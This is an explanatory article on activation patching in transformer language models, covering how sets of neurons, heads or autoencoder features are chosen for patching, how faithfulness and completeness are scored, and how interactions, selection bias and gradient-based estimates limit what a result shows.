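# Choosing which neurons or features to patch in activation patching, and what the choice lets one conclude

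## How activation patching works and where the choice of a set enters

Activation patching is an experimental technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which internal computations of a neural network produce its behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some of its internal values, and writes them into a run on a second input. If the output changes, the overwritten values carried information that differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that the technique and its close relatives have several other names, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

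A language model has too many internal values to test every combination. Pythia-1b, a small open model, has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons each, or 131,072 neurons for each word or word-piece of text. Even twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets. So researchers have to choose which values to copy, and their choice limits what they can conclude from the result.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running sum at a token's position is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

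r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) the output of its MLP block. The attention block consists of several heads. Each head collects information from the current and earlier positions and adds it to the stream at the current one, which is how the plural of "parents" can reach a later position where the model has to produce a verb. The MLP block works on one position at a time: it multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

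*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for one of the numbers in the middle of the MLP block, just after the nonlinearity. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors weighted by the neurons' values. Because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, single neurons are more likely to mean something on their own. In a purely linear layer, one could rotate the axes, undo the rotation in the next matrix and get identical outputs, so the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity, so two papers that both count neurons may be counting different things.

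### One experiment, step by step

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test. A model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". In this example, "The parents" is the base input and "The parent" is the source input.

1. Run the model on "The parent" and save its internal values.
2. Run it on "The parents" without interfering, and record the output measure.
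3. Run it on "The parents" again, but overwrite the units in a chosen set S with their saved values from "The parent". Let the model compute everything downstream as usual.
4. Record the output measure again and compare.

The output measure m is usually the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". It is positive on the base input and negative on the source input if the model gets both right. Anything that raises both verbs equally cancels out. The effect of S is then

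Δ(S) = m(base, with S patched from source) − m(base)

Some papers flip the sign. Raw differences are also hard to compare across prompts, so Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, divides by the whole gap between the two runs:

ρ(S) = Δ(S) / [m(source) − m(base)]

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the source output. Scores can also fall outside that range.

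*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports results for pythia-1b on pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The average log-probability difference, which equals the logit difference when the two tokens follow the same input, was +3.48 on base inputs and −3.48 on source inputs. Swapping in the source values of 18 neurons and one attention head lowered it to −2.29 on base inputs, a change of 5.77 out of a possible 6.96, or 83%. A patch that only removed the information about grammatical number, leaving the model with no preference, would score 50%, because the base and source values are symmetric around zero. The actual score is well above that, so the swapped units must carry the source's grammatical number to some degree.

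Other scales use different reference points. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, divides by the base run's margin, so a score of 1 means a tie between the two answers.

### Three forms of the patch

Write h_b for the model's state at some place in the base run and h_s for the state at the same place in the source run. Every patch has the form

h′ = h_b + (the part of h_s − h_b that S picks out)

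and the forms differ in how S does the picking.

If S is a set of coordinates, such as neurons, then h′ = h_b + D(h_s − h_b), where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each member of S and 0 elsewhere. This replaces the chosen coordinates of h_b with those of h_s.

If the model stores grammatical number along a direction that cuts across many coordinates, a subspace is the more natural choice. The patched state is then h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b), where P projects onto the subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) treats this as a generalisation of ordinary patching, with subspaces as small as a single dimension. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers both cases with one formula, h′ = h_b + W⁻¹DW(h_s − h_b). An invertible matrix W transforms the state, the entries selected by D are swapped,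 and W⁻¹ transforms the result back. This is coordinate patching when W is the identity and a projection when W is a rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the matrix W by training.

A third option takes its units from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus an error term. With f_j for the direction of feature j and c_j for its weight, the patch that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used is

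h′ = h_b + Σ (c_j(h_s) − c_j(h_b)) f_j, summed over the features j in S

The error term keeps its base value, so even a patch of every feature in the dictionary generally falls short of h_s.

Whole-state patching replaces the entire state, so h′ = h_s. The experimenter still picks a layer and a position, but there is no set to search for and no subspace to train. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched at the position of the subject noun in early layers, and the predicted verb switched to match the new noun's number. However, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) cautions that replacing a whole residual state may transfer several properties at once, and only a tightly matched pair of inputs prevents the unwanted ones from transferring.

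Partial patches have a different problem because they combine parts of two states into a hybrid that may lie outside the range of natural states. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural states that fill a disc of radius r. If a patch takes the first coordinate from a state at the disc's right edge, (r, 0), and the second from a state at its top, (0, r), the patched state is (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape. Grant and colleagues don't dismiss such patches, because a departure that has no effect on later layers does no harm to a claim about the model's behaviour. But a departure that activates a pathway the model never uses on ordinary inputs can make a false hypothesis look right. Whole-state patching avoids hybrids at the patched place, though the copied state may still fit badly with the rest of the base run.

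### Unit, rule and number

Choosing S involves deciding what counts as a unit, how to select units, and how many to include. Experiments on similar questions make these choices very differently. Several rely on attribution scores, which are gradient-based estimates of the effect of patching each unit, because they avoid a separate patched run for every unit.

| Experiment | Unit | Rule | Number |
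|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, agreement | Mainly neurons, each token position counted separately | Highest attribution scores | Varied, with performance plotted against size |
| Yao and colleagues, agreement | Neurons at the subject and at the prediction position, plus one head | Attribution scores and some hand-picked additions, then pruning | 18 neurons, down from 21 candidates |
| Yavuz, two-step questions | Neurons at the last token of the prompt | Patch the 300 with the best scores one by one; keep the 6 strongest and the next 6 by score | 12 |
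| Cunningham and colleagues, IOI | Features of a sparse autoencoder | A search that puts the features in order | The first k, for a range of k |

None of these rules is obviously the right one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure took several judgement calls and that nothing guarantees the best or the smallest circuit. For comparison, they also swapped the same head together with all the neurons in the layers and positions they had searched. This scored 88%, against 83% for the head and 18 neurons, so the small set captures most of the effect available there with about one six-thousandth of the neurons.

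Leaving a decision unreported limits what readers can conclude. Yavuz discusses a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 "Lion King" neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91. This is decent evidence that the group matters. But the public write-up doesn't explain how Goodfire chose the number 18, and readers can't tell whether removing four of these neurons, or four quite different ones, would have had the same effect. Ranking single neurons doesn't settle this either, because the effect of removing a set need not equal the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

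Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching coarse units first, such as the residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to finer units and finally to path patching. Path patching lets a patch reach only one chosen downstream component, so it tests which components act on each other directly.

### Restoring, destroying, exploring, confirming

In the agreement pair, both inputs are good English and each has a correct answer, so it makes little difference which one is the base. Many experiments instead use a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted one, on which it doesn't. The choice of base then determines what the experiment tests. Copying clean values into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether S is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run (noising) tests whether S is necessary for the behaviour.

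Restoring a component in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean run can give different results. If the output requires both A and B, restoring A alone does not recover the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either A or B is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the behaviour, and corrupting only one leaves it intact.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean value is enough to recover "Prize", because that value already includes the head's contribution. A search that relies only on restoration could therefore return this neuron and miss the head.

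They also distinguish exploring from confirming. To find candidates, a researcher patches units one at a time across layers and positions, preferably with input pairs that differ in one narrow respect. To confirm a proposed set, the researcher patches many units together, on prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. The most direct check is to corrupt all the units outside the set and see whether the behaviour survives.

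It's safer to choose units on one set of pairs and measure their effect on another, since a unit picked for its large effect on certain pairs will tend to have a smaller effect on new ones. Arora and colleagues chose their neurons on 300 pairs for each task and measured the result on 40 held-out pairs. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs for choosing and 192 for measuring.

### Mean ablation, faithfulness and completeness

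Removing a unit requires choosing a replacement for its value. Zero is the simplest choice, but *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task, argues that zero is arbitrary because later parts of the model may rely on the unit's average value as a constant. The paper uses mean ablation, which replaces a unit's value with its average over a dataset. This removes what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant.

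The result of patching can depend heavily on the replacement value. In Yavuz's experiments, setting twelve selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the model's margin on questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions, or with the average of those values, barely changed the margin. The neurons' values hardly vary from question to question, so zeroing removed a nearly constant value, and there was no sign that it removed information about a particular city.

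The dataset used to compute the average therefore matters too. Every IOI prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names. For example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should supply "Mary". An average over such prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists further objections to mean ablation, such as that it can push a model into unnatural states, but still uses it and notes that it gives much more complete circuits than patching does. This is expected, because a patch between matched inputs doesn't change anything the inputs share.

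Researchers call a selected set of units that supposedly carries out a task a circuit, C. Let M be the full model, m(M) its average output measure, m(C) the measure when they mean-ablate everything outside C, m(M∖C) the measure when they ablate C itself, and m(∅) the measure when they ablate everything. Then

Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

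In a model with a logit difference of 4, where ablating everything gives 0, a circuit that gives 3.6 alone and leaves 0.4 when removed has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a completeness of 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues score circuits this way, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) keeps the convention.

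"Everything" here means every unit under study, which is rarely the whole network. Marks and colleagues start measuring faithfulness at layer 2, and Yao and colleagues leave out the first MLP block at the subject because ablating it breaks the model. Percentages from different papers therefore have different denominators.

The IOI paper defines the same words differently. Faithfulness is the difference |m(M) − m(C)|, so smaller is better. The circuit of 26 attention heads came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, and so kept 87% of its performance. Completeness requires that |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| be small for every subset K of the circuit, which tests whether the circuit leaves out redundant components. If a model has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can do the task, a set that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. It is not complete, because when K is that whole circuit,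 removing K leaves the set empty while the model can still do the task with the other circuit.

The two senses of completeness are related through the case where K is the whole of C. The IOI criterion then compares m(∅) with m(M∖C), and the difference is the numerator of the completeness score in Marks and colleagues. Their score therefore checks one knockout, while the IOI criterion requires about 67 million for a 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of these. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search found subsets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Their results also show that faithfulness alone is a poor way to decide between two candidate sets. A smaller, naive circuit they built came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26 heads did, but random knockouts easily showed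 that it was incomplete.

### What a result covers

The first limit follows from the patch formula. A patch changes nothing wherever h_s equals h_b. If some neurons register that a verb is due, and have the same values after "The parents" as after "The parent", patching between these inputs will not find them, even if the model depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these two prompts finds the components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden, but misses any that only register that the answer should be a country.

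A patching result doesn't show how the model behaves on prompts that weren't tested, and a circuit that passes the test may not be the smallest one that would pass. Zhao adds that a successful patch doesn't show that the patched state is the only cause. The state may still matter if the patch fails, because the model may have a redundant route or the copied value may clash with its new context.

One has to measure how well a set carries over to other prompts. Yao and colleagues found a set of 18 neurons and one attention head using a single sentence template. The same set scored between 78% and 89% on three other templates and 82% on sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed on templates with an added adverb.

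## What can be derived about a chosen set before any experiment

Two limits on choosing units follow from arithmetic alone. First, the units' separate effects don't determine their combined effect. Second, units chosen for their large measured effects have, on average, smaller true effects than measured. Both limits hold for any fixed list of units, whether neurons, attention heads or SAE features. A subspace found by training needs a separate theorem because the candidate subspaces form a continuum.

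### When two effects don't add up

The interaction between units i and j is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out:

I(i,j) = Δ({i,j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

In a toy network, the output is 1 when the network shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, and only units A and B differ between the clean and corrupted runs. I is the effect of restoring both units minus the effects of restoring each one alone. If either unit is enough to produce the behaviour (the OR case), I = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the behaviour requires both (the AND case), I = 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

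| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, restoring | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR, corrupting | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| AND, restoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND, corrupting | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Reversing the direction swaps which case shows single effects but leaves the interaction I unchanged. In both directions, I equals m(1,1) − m(1,0) − m(0,1) + m(0,0), where the numbers in brackets are the states of A and B. This assumes that A and B are the only difference between the runs. In a real network, everything else is corrupted in one direction and clean in the other, so the two measurements of I can differ.

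*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds an ADDER case, in which the units' separate effects add up and the interaction is zero. It proves that corrupting recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but at most part of an OR gate, while restoring recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. The proof assumes that the gate feeds directly into the output.

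One of their toy circuits shows how this affects faithfulness and completeness. Let the output be (A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4), with a full score of 2. The set {A1, A2, A3} reaches 2 by itself, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. But ablating it leaves A4, which supplies half the output, so its completeness is 0.5 when it should be 0. Ablating the set {A1, A3, A4} reduces the output to 0, but by itself this set reaches only half the score. Only the set of all four units passes both tests. A search that prunes for faithfulness will drop either A3 or A4, depending on which it tries first.

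Effects can also cancel when they are additive. If patching A raises the output by 0.5, patching B lowers it by 0.5, and their interaction is zero, patching both leaves the output unchanged. Patching coarse units first and looking only inside those that show an effect can therefore miss such pairs.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem with attention heads that consistently work against the correct answer. Suppose six units each add 1 to the logit difference and three each subtract 1, so the full model scores 3. A set of three helpful units also scores 3, so it looks perfectly faithful even though it omits half of the helpful units and all of the harmful ones. Heimersheim and Nanda call this problem unsolved. One proposal is to measure KL divergence, which compares the whole output distribution with the full model's and penalises deviations in either direction. This would penalise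 a set of four helpful units, which scores 4, but not necessarily the set of three.

### Why a ranking can miss the decisive set

Each of n units is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. The effects of single units and the interactions among two or more units make up 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, and without further assumptions about the network, none of them can be derived from the others. The 131,072 neurons at one position in Pythia-1b form about 8.6 billion pairs. Even if the size of the set is fixed, there are many choices, with about 9 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 12 neurons from a shortlist of 300.

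Most researchers therefore rank units by their single effects and take the top of the list. A network with five units is enough to show how this fails. Let the output be

0.60 × (A AND B) + 0.25 × (C OR D) + 0.15 × E

| Unit | Restored alone | Corrupted alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, each | 0 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| C and D, each | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| E | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

A researcher who restores units one at a time will pick C and D as the best pair. Their individual scores sum to 0.50, but together they restore only 0.25. The best pair is A and B, which together restore 0.60 but tie for last place individually. No ranking of these units can give the best set at every size, because the best single unit (C or D) isn't in the best pair.

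Ranking in both directions would find all five units, but this method doesn't work in every case. If the output is (A AND B) OR (C AND D), restoring any one unit doesn't change the output because its partner is still corrupted, and corrupting any one doesn't change it because the other pair is intact. All four units score zero in both directions, although together they completely determine the output.

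Removing units one at a time has a similar weakness, because it can stop at a set that is larger than necessary. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) build a circuit from XOR operations, where the XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The whole circuit outputs the input bit x₂. One set of three units computes x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the two copies of x₁ cancel, so the set also outputs x₂. Removing any one of the three makes the output wrong on some inputs, so the procedure stops there, even though removing both copies of x₁ at once would leave a single unit that is correct on every input.

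Hadad and colleagues separate several meanings of "minimal". A set is locally minimal if no single unit can be removed, subset-minimal if no group of units can be removed, and cardinally minimal if no smaller set works anywhere in the network. The weakest notion, quasi-minimality, only requires that at least one unit be indispensable. A greedy search that keeps passing over the network until no single unit can be removed guarantees only local minimality, and the number of tests it needs may grow with the square of the network's size. So when a paper reports that every unit in its circuit is necessary, it matters whether the researchers removed units one at a time or in groups.

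### Overdetermined causes

The OR case is an old difficulty in the philosophy of causation. On the counterfactual theory, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Neither throw meets this condition, because the bottle would have broken without it. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that patching experiments have the same problem, because they too test whether the output depends on a component.

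This also happens with continuous values. Mueller describes two neurons that both push a later unit towards a ceiling. Suppose each neuron contributes 0.9 and the later unit cannot exceed 1. Removing one neuron lowers the unit's value from 1 to 0.9, and removing both lowers it to 0. The individual effects are 0.1 each, so they add up to only a fifth of the joint effect. A researcher who keeps only units with effects above 0.15 would discard both neurons.

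Mueller distinguishes simultaneous causes from preemption, in which one component suppresses another that would otherwise produce the same effect, as happens with backup heads in language models. Preemption is easier to investigate because one can ablate the components already found and see whether new ones then matter. With simultaneous causes, there is no obvious place to start. Mueller recommends using more varied data and patching in both directions, including setting a normally inactive unit to a high value. Greedy search over sets is a compromise, since testing every combination is infeasible.

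How much this matters depends on how often it happens, and Mueller acknowledges that in 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the same way, their contributions usually add, so each has a measurable effect. Missing a few redundant units may be acceptable if it keeps the search tractable, unless the omissions are systematic. Mueller argues that they could be, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. That seems right, and it is a reason to check for such omissions, but it doesn't show that they are large.

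### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, give each unit a single score that takes its combinations with other units into account. Put the units in some order, patch them in one after another, and record how much the output changes when unit i joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! orders:

φᵢ = average of [Δ(P ∪ {i}) − Δ(P)]

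where P is the set of units that come before i. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies this to attention heads, with a switch that turns each head on or off and with performance measured relative to the model with every head off.

With two units the formula reduces to φ_A = Δ({A}) + I(A,B)/2, so each unit receives half of the interaction. The values always sum to the effect of patching every unit, whereas single-unit effects need not. In the five-unit network, A and B correctly rank highest, but E ranks third, even though patching {A, B, E} restores 0.75 and patching {A, B, C} would restore 0.85.

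Averaging also hides how the units interact. Each unit gets 1 − ½ = ½ in the OR case and 0 + ½ = ½ in the AND case, so the values don't distinguish units that can substitute for each other from units that are both indispensable. With XOR, patching either unit from a base of 0 changes the output to 1 and patching both changes it back, so each unit gets a Shapley value of 0 even though it can flip the output by itself.

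The exact calculation also requires too many evaluations to be practical. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) gives the number for N heads as 2ᴺ, which is about 2 × 10⁴³ for 144 heads. The practical alternative is to sample random orders. The paper's method stops following an order once fewer than half of the heads remain, and stops sampling a head once it is reasonably clear whether the head's value is positive or negative. This is enough to separate helpful heads from harmful ones, but it estimates the size of each value less precisely, and a researcher who then picks the heads with the largest sampled values runs into the second problem.

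### The largest of many noisy measurements

A unit's patching score has sampling error because it depends on which input pairs the researcher uses, even though patching the same pair twice gives the same result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats the score as a sample mean, which estimates the average effect over all inputs of some kind from a few hundred of them. If a unit's effect varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.4, its average over 400 independent pairs has a standard error of 0.4/√400 = 0.02. The paper adds that the selection step can turn small fluctuations in these scores into large differences between circuits.

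Suppose there are 10,000 units, none has any true average effect, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.02. The largest score will, on average, be 3.85 standard errors above zero, or 0.077. If effects are measured as shares of the gap between the base and source outputs, that unit appears to account for almost 8% of the behaviour. Testing it as if it were the only unit tested would give a p-value of about 0.0001.

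The top 100 units are the top 1%, which begins at 2.33 standard errors. The average of a normal distribution above that point is the height of the curve there divided by the area beyond it, 0.0267/0.01 = 2.67 standard errors, or about 0.053. The scores of these 100 units therefore sum to about 5.3, although the true sum is 0. If the researcher also chose the size of the set to maximise the sum, the set would include all of the roughly 5,000 units with positive scores, and the total would be about 80.

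Patching the 100 units together on the pairs used for the search wouldn't expose the mistake. If their effects add, the joint patch would also give 5.3, because these are the pairs on which the units' effects happened to be large.

The size of the problem depends on a few things:

- The number of units matters less than one might expect. With 100 units the largest score would be about 0.050, and with 131,072 about 0.089.
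- The standard error matters in direct proportion, so halving the overstatement takes four times as many pairs.
- Units measured on the same pairs have correlated errors. If every two units' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the expected maximum would fall to about 0.054.
- Real effects reduce the overstatement in relative terms. Suppose true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and the standard error is s. A unit's expected true effect is then its measured effect times τ²/(τ² + s²). With τ = s = 0.02, a score of 0.06 suggests a true effect of 0.03. With τ = 0.06 it suggests 0.054.

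The problem is worse for interactions because the same 10,000 units form about 50 million pairs. If each measured interaction had an independent error of 0.02, the largest measurement would be about 0.11 even if every true interaction were zero.

Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022), in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, simulated a similar mistake in another field. They generated unrelated variables, so the correct causal graph had no arrows, and ran a standard algorithm that adds or removes arrows between variables as long as a score improves. They picked one discovered arrow at random and used the same data to compute a 95% confidence interval for its effect, which should exclude the true value only 5% of the time. Over 1,000 repetitions with 5 variables, the interval missed the true value more than 5% of the time when samples were small. With 10 variables, the error rate exceeded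 5% even with 10,000 data points.

A rough calculation shows why so much data didn't help. The algorithm's score favours a new arrow when the squared test statistic exceeds the logarithm of the sample size, which for 10,000 points means a statistic above 3.03. Chance produces that 0.24% of the time for any one pair, and 10 variables form 45 pairs, so about one run in ten should contain a false arrow. A 95% interval excludes zero whenever the statistic exceeds 1.96, so practically every false arrow looks significant. Gradu and colleagues counted runs that found no arrows as correct, so the error rate among runs that reported an arrow was much higher still.

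### Fresh data and inference conditional on selection

Measuring the chosen units on new pairs removes the overstatement. The errors on the new pairs are independent of the errors that got the units selected, so each unit's expected new score is its true effect. In the example, the 100 new scores would sum to 0 on average, with a standard error of 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, so the total of 5.3 would fall to something like 0.1 or −0.3.

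This corrects the estimate, so the researcher can see that the 100 units are useless, but it doesn't change which units were chosen. The new pairs also stop being fresh once someone uses the result to adjust the set. Unless the researcher patches the units, the new pairs won't correct an error that recurs on every pair, such as a gradient-based score misjudging a unit's effect in the same way each time.

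Data splitting provides fresh data for the final estimate by holding out part of the existing data during selection. If 400 pairs give a standard error of 0.02, each half of 200 gives 0.028, so both the selection and the final estimate become noisier. The halves must also be independent, because near-copies of the same sentence in both would carry some of the selection error into the final estimate.

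Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, review the alternatives. They start by simulating 100 candidates with no true effect and computing an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the one that scored highest. The interval contained the true value in 0.85% of 2,000 simulated datasets. This is about the expected rate, because the interval can contain the true value only if all 100 scores are below 1.645 standard errors, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Coverage rose to 78% when one candidate had a true effect of 3.5 standard errors and to 89% when the effect was 7 standard errors, because selection does little harm when one candidate clearly stands out.

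The usual Bonferroni correction, which widens the intervals to allow for 100 comparisons, only partly solves this. In a simulation with one real effect of 4 standard errors, the widened 90% intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate was selected. Neufeld and colleagues argue that an interval should be reliable for the selected candidate, since that is the one people will use.

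Inference conditional on selection is meant to achieve this without setting any data aside. Because the winner's score had to exceed the runner-up's, one treats it as a draw from a normal distribution restricted to values above the runner-up's score, and finds the true effects compatible with it. Suppose the best unit scores 0.077 and the next 0.072. The ordinary 90% interval runs from 0.044 to 0.110, but the conditional interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.10, because a narrow win is weak evidence that the unit has a positive effect. If the runner-up were far behind, the two intervals would nearly coincide. Conditional intervals can be extremely wide when the top scores are close, and their expected width is infinite.

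Adding a little randomness to the selection avoids this. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, study the case closest to circuit selection, where a researcher keeps the top k candidates. They choose a set at random, making sets with higher total scores much more likely, and then correct for the known probabilities. In their first simulated example, the standard conditional intervals were almost six times as long as theirs. Data splitting gave intervals closer in length to theirs, but it selected noticeably worse candidates because it used only half the data for selection.

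These methods need a selection rule that one can write down. Data splitting doesn't, so it is more practical for most patching experiments. Yao and colleagues, for example, made several judgement calls in their procedure, so it would be very hard to work out the distribution of a score conditional on the selection. Data splitting avoids that calculation by measuring the finished set on pairs that played no part in any of those decisions.

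## Methods for choosing the set, and benchmark comparisons of them

Researchers can use held-out pairs to get an unbiased measurement of a finished set, but they still need a way to find a good one. They can patch units and record the effects, estimate the effects from gradients, choose units by what each seems to represent, or train the selection directly.

### Patching one unit at a time

The simplest rule is to patch each of the n units separately on every input pair, average the effects, and keep the k units with the largest averages. This takes n patched runs per pair. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. The model has 256 neurons for every head, so the same search over neurons would take about 31 million runs.

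Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured effects this way in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, an early use of patching on language models. To test neurons, they gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured how strongly it preferred "she" to "he". They then ran the prompt with "man" in place of "nurse" and copied the resulting neuron values into the original run, one neuron at a time. To test attention heads, they used sentences that already contained a pronoun, and copied values from the same sentence with "he" in place of "she". A small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. They built larger sets of attention heads by taking the heads with the largest separate effects and, alternatively, by adding heads greedily.

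A greedy search starts with the best single unit. It then patches that unit together with each of the others, keeps the best pair, and continues adding one unit at a time until the set has k members. Choosing 12 units from a shortlist of 300 takes 300 + 299 + … + 289 = 3,534 runs per prompt pair, compared with 300 runs for ranking all 300 individually.

The extra runs help with units that can replace each other, but not with units that only work together. In the earlier five-unit network, the output is 0.60 × (A AND B) + 0.25 × (C OR D) + 0.15 × E. Ranking picks C and D, which restore 0.25. A greedy search picks C and then E, because D adds nothing once C is included, for a total of 0.40. It misses A and B, which restore 0.60, because neither has any effect without the other. Starting with all five units and repeatedly removing the one whose removal lowers the output least would leave A and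 B. But going from 300 units to 12 by removal takes about 45,000 runs per pair, and removal can also get stuck, as in the XOR example.

Papers also use "greedy" more loosely. Arora and colleagues use it for taking the k units with the highest attribution scores, without measuring again after each choice.

### Estimating every patch from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the n patched runs with a linear estimate. Write aᵢ for the value of unit i. Its score is

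AtPᵢ = (aᵢ(source) − aᵢ(base)) × ∂m/∂aᵢ, with the slope taken in the base run

This is the distance the patch would move the unit, multiplied by the rate at which the output measure changes as the unit starts to move. If the unit is a vector, such as a head's output, one multiplies coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. Two forward passes give the values, and one backward pass gives the rates for every unit at once. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so in the GPT-2 XL example the method uses roughly 1/30,000 of the compute needed to patch each head.

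The attribution scores of a layer's neurons add up to the layer's score. Nanda counts this as an advantage because one can break any score down into parts. It also means the method assumes no interactions within a layer. Ranking by attribution score therefore has the weaknesses of ranking by single effects, plus any error in the estimate.

That error can be large. Suppose patching a unit moves the input of a later neuron from −1 to 1. Many models use the activation function GELU, which turns an input x into x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The neuron's output rises from −0.16 to 0.84, a change of 1. But the slope of GELU at −1 is −0.083, so the linear estimate of the change is 2 × (−0.083) = −0.17, which is too small and has the wrong sign.

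On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of single heads and most layers, but bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP block. Transformers rescale the residual stream before passing it to each block, so a change is small only if it is small relative to the rest of the stream, which is never true of a patch that replaces the entire stream.

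Integrated gradients reduces this error by using the average slope between the base value and the source value:

IGᵢ = (aᵢ(source) − aᵢ(base)) × average of ∂m/∂aᵢ along the path from base to source

If only unit i moves, this is exact, because the average slope times the distance equals the total change. In the GELU example it gives 1. In practice one samples the slope at a few points, and Arora and colleagues used 10 backward passes. Moving each unit alone would take more computation than patching it, so the method saves computation only when many units move together.

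The meaning of the score depends on which activations are patched. In the earlier example, two neurons each contribute 0.9 to a later unit whose value is capped at 1. Suppose both contribute 0 in the source run.

- Attribution patching gives both neurons a score of 0, because the later unit is at its ceiling and small changes do nothing.
- Integrated gradients with one neuron moving gives −0.1, its effect when patched alone.
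- Integrated gradients with both moving gives −0.5 each. Their sum falls from 1.8 to 0, and the slope is 1 over the last 56% of the way. The scores add up to the joint effect of −1.

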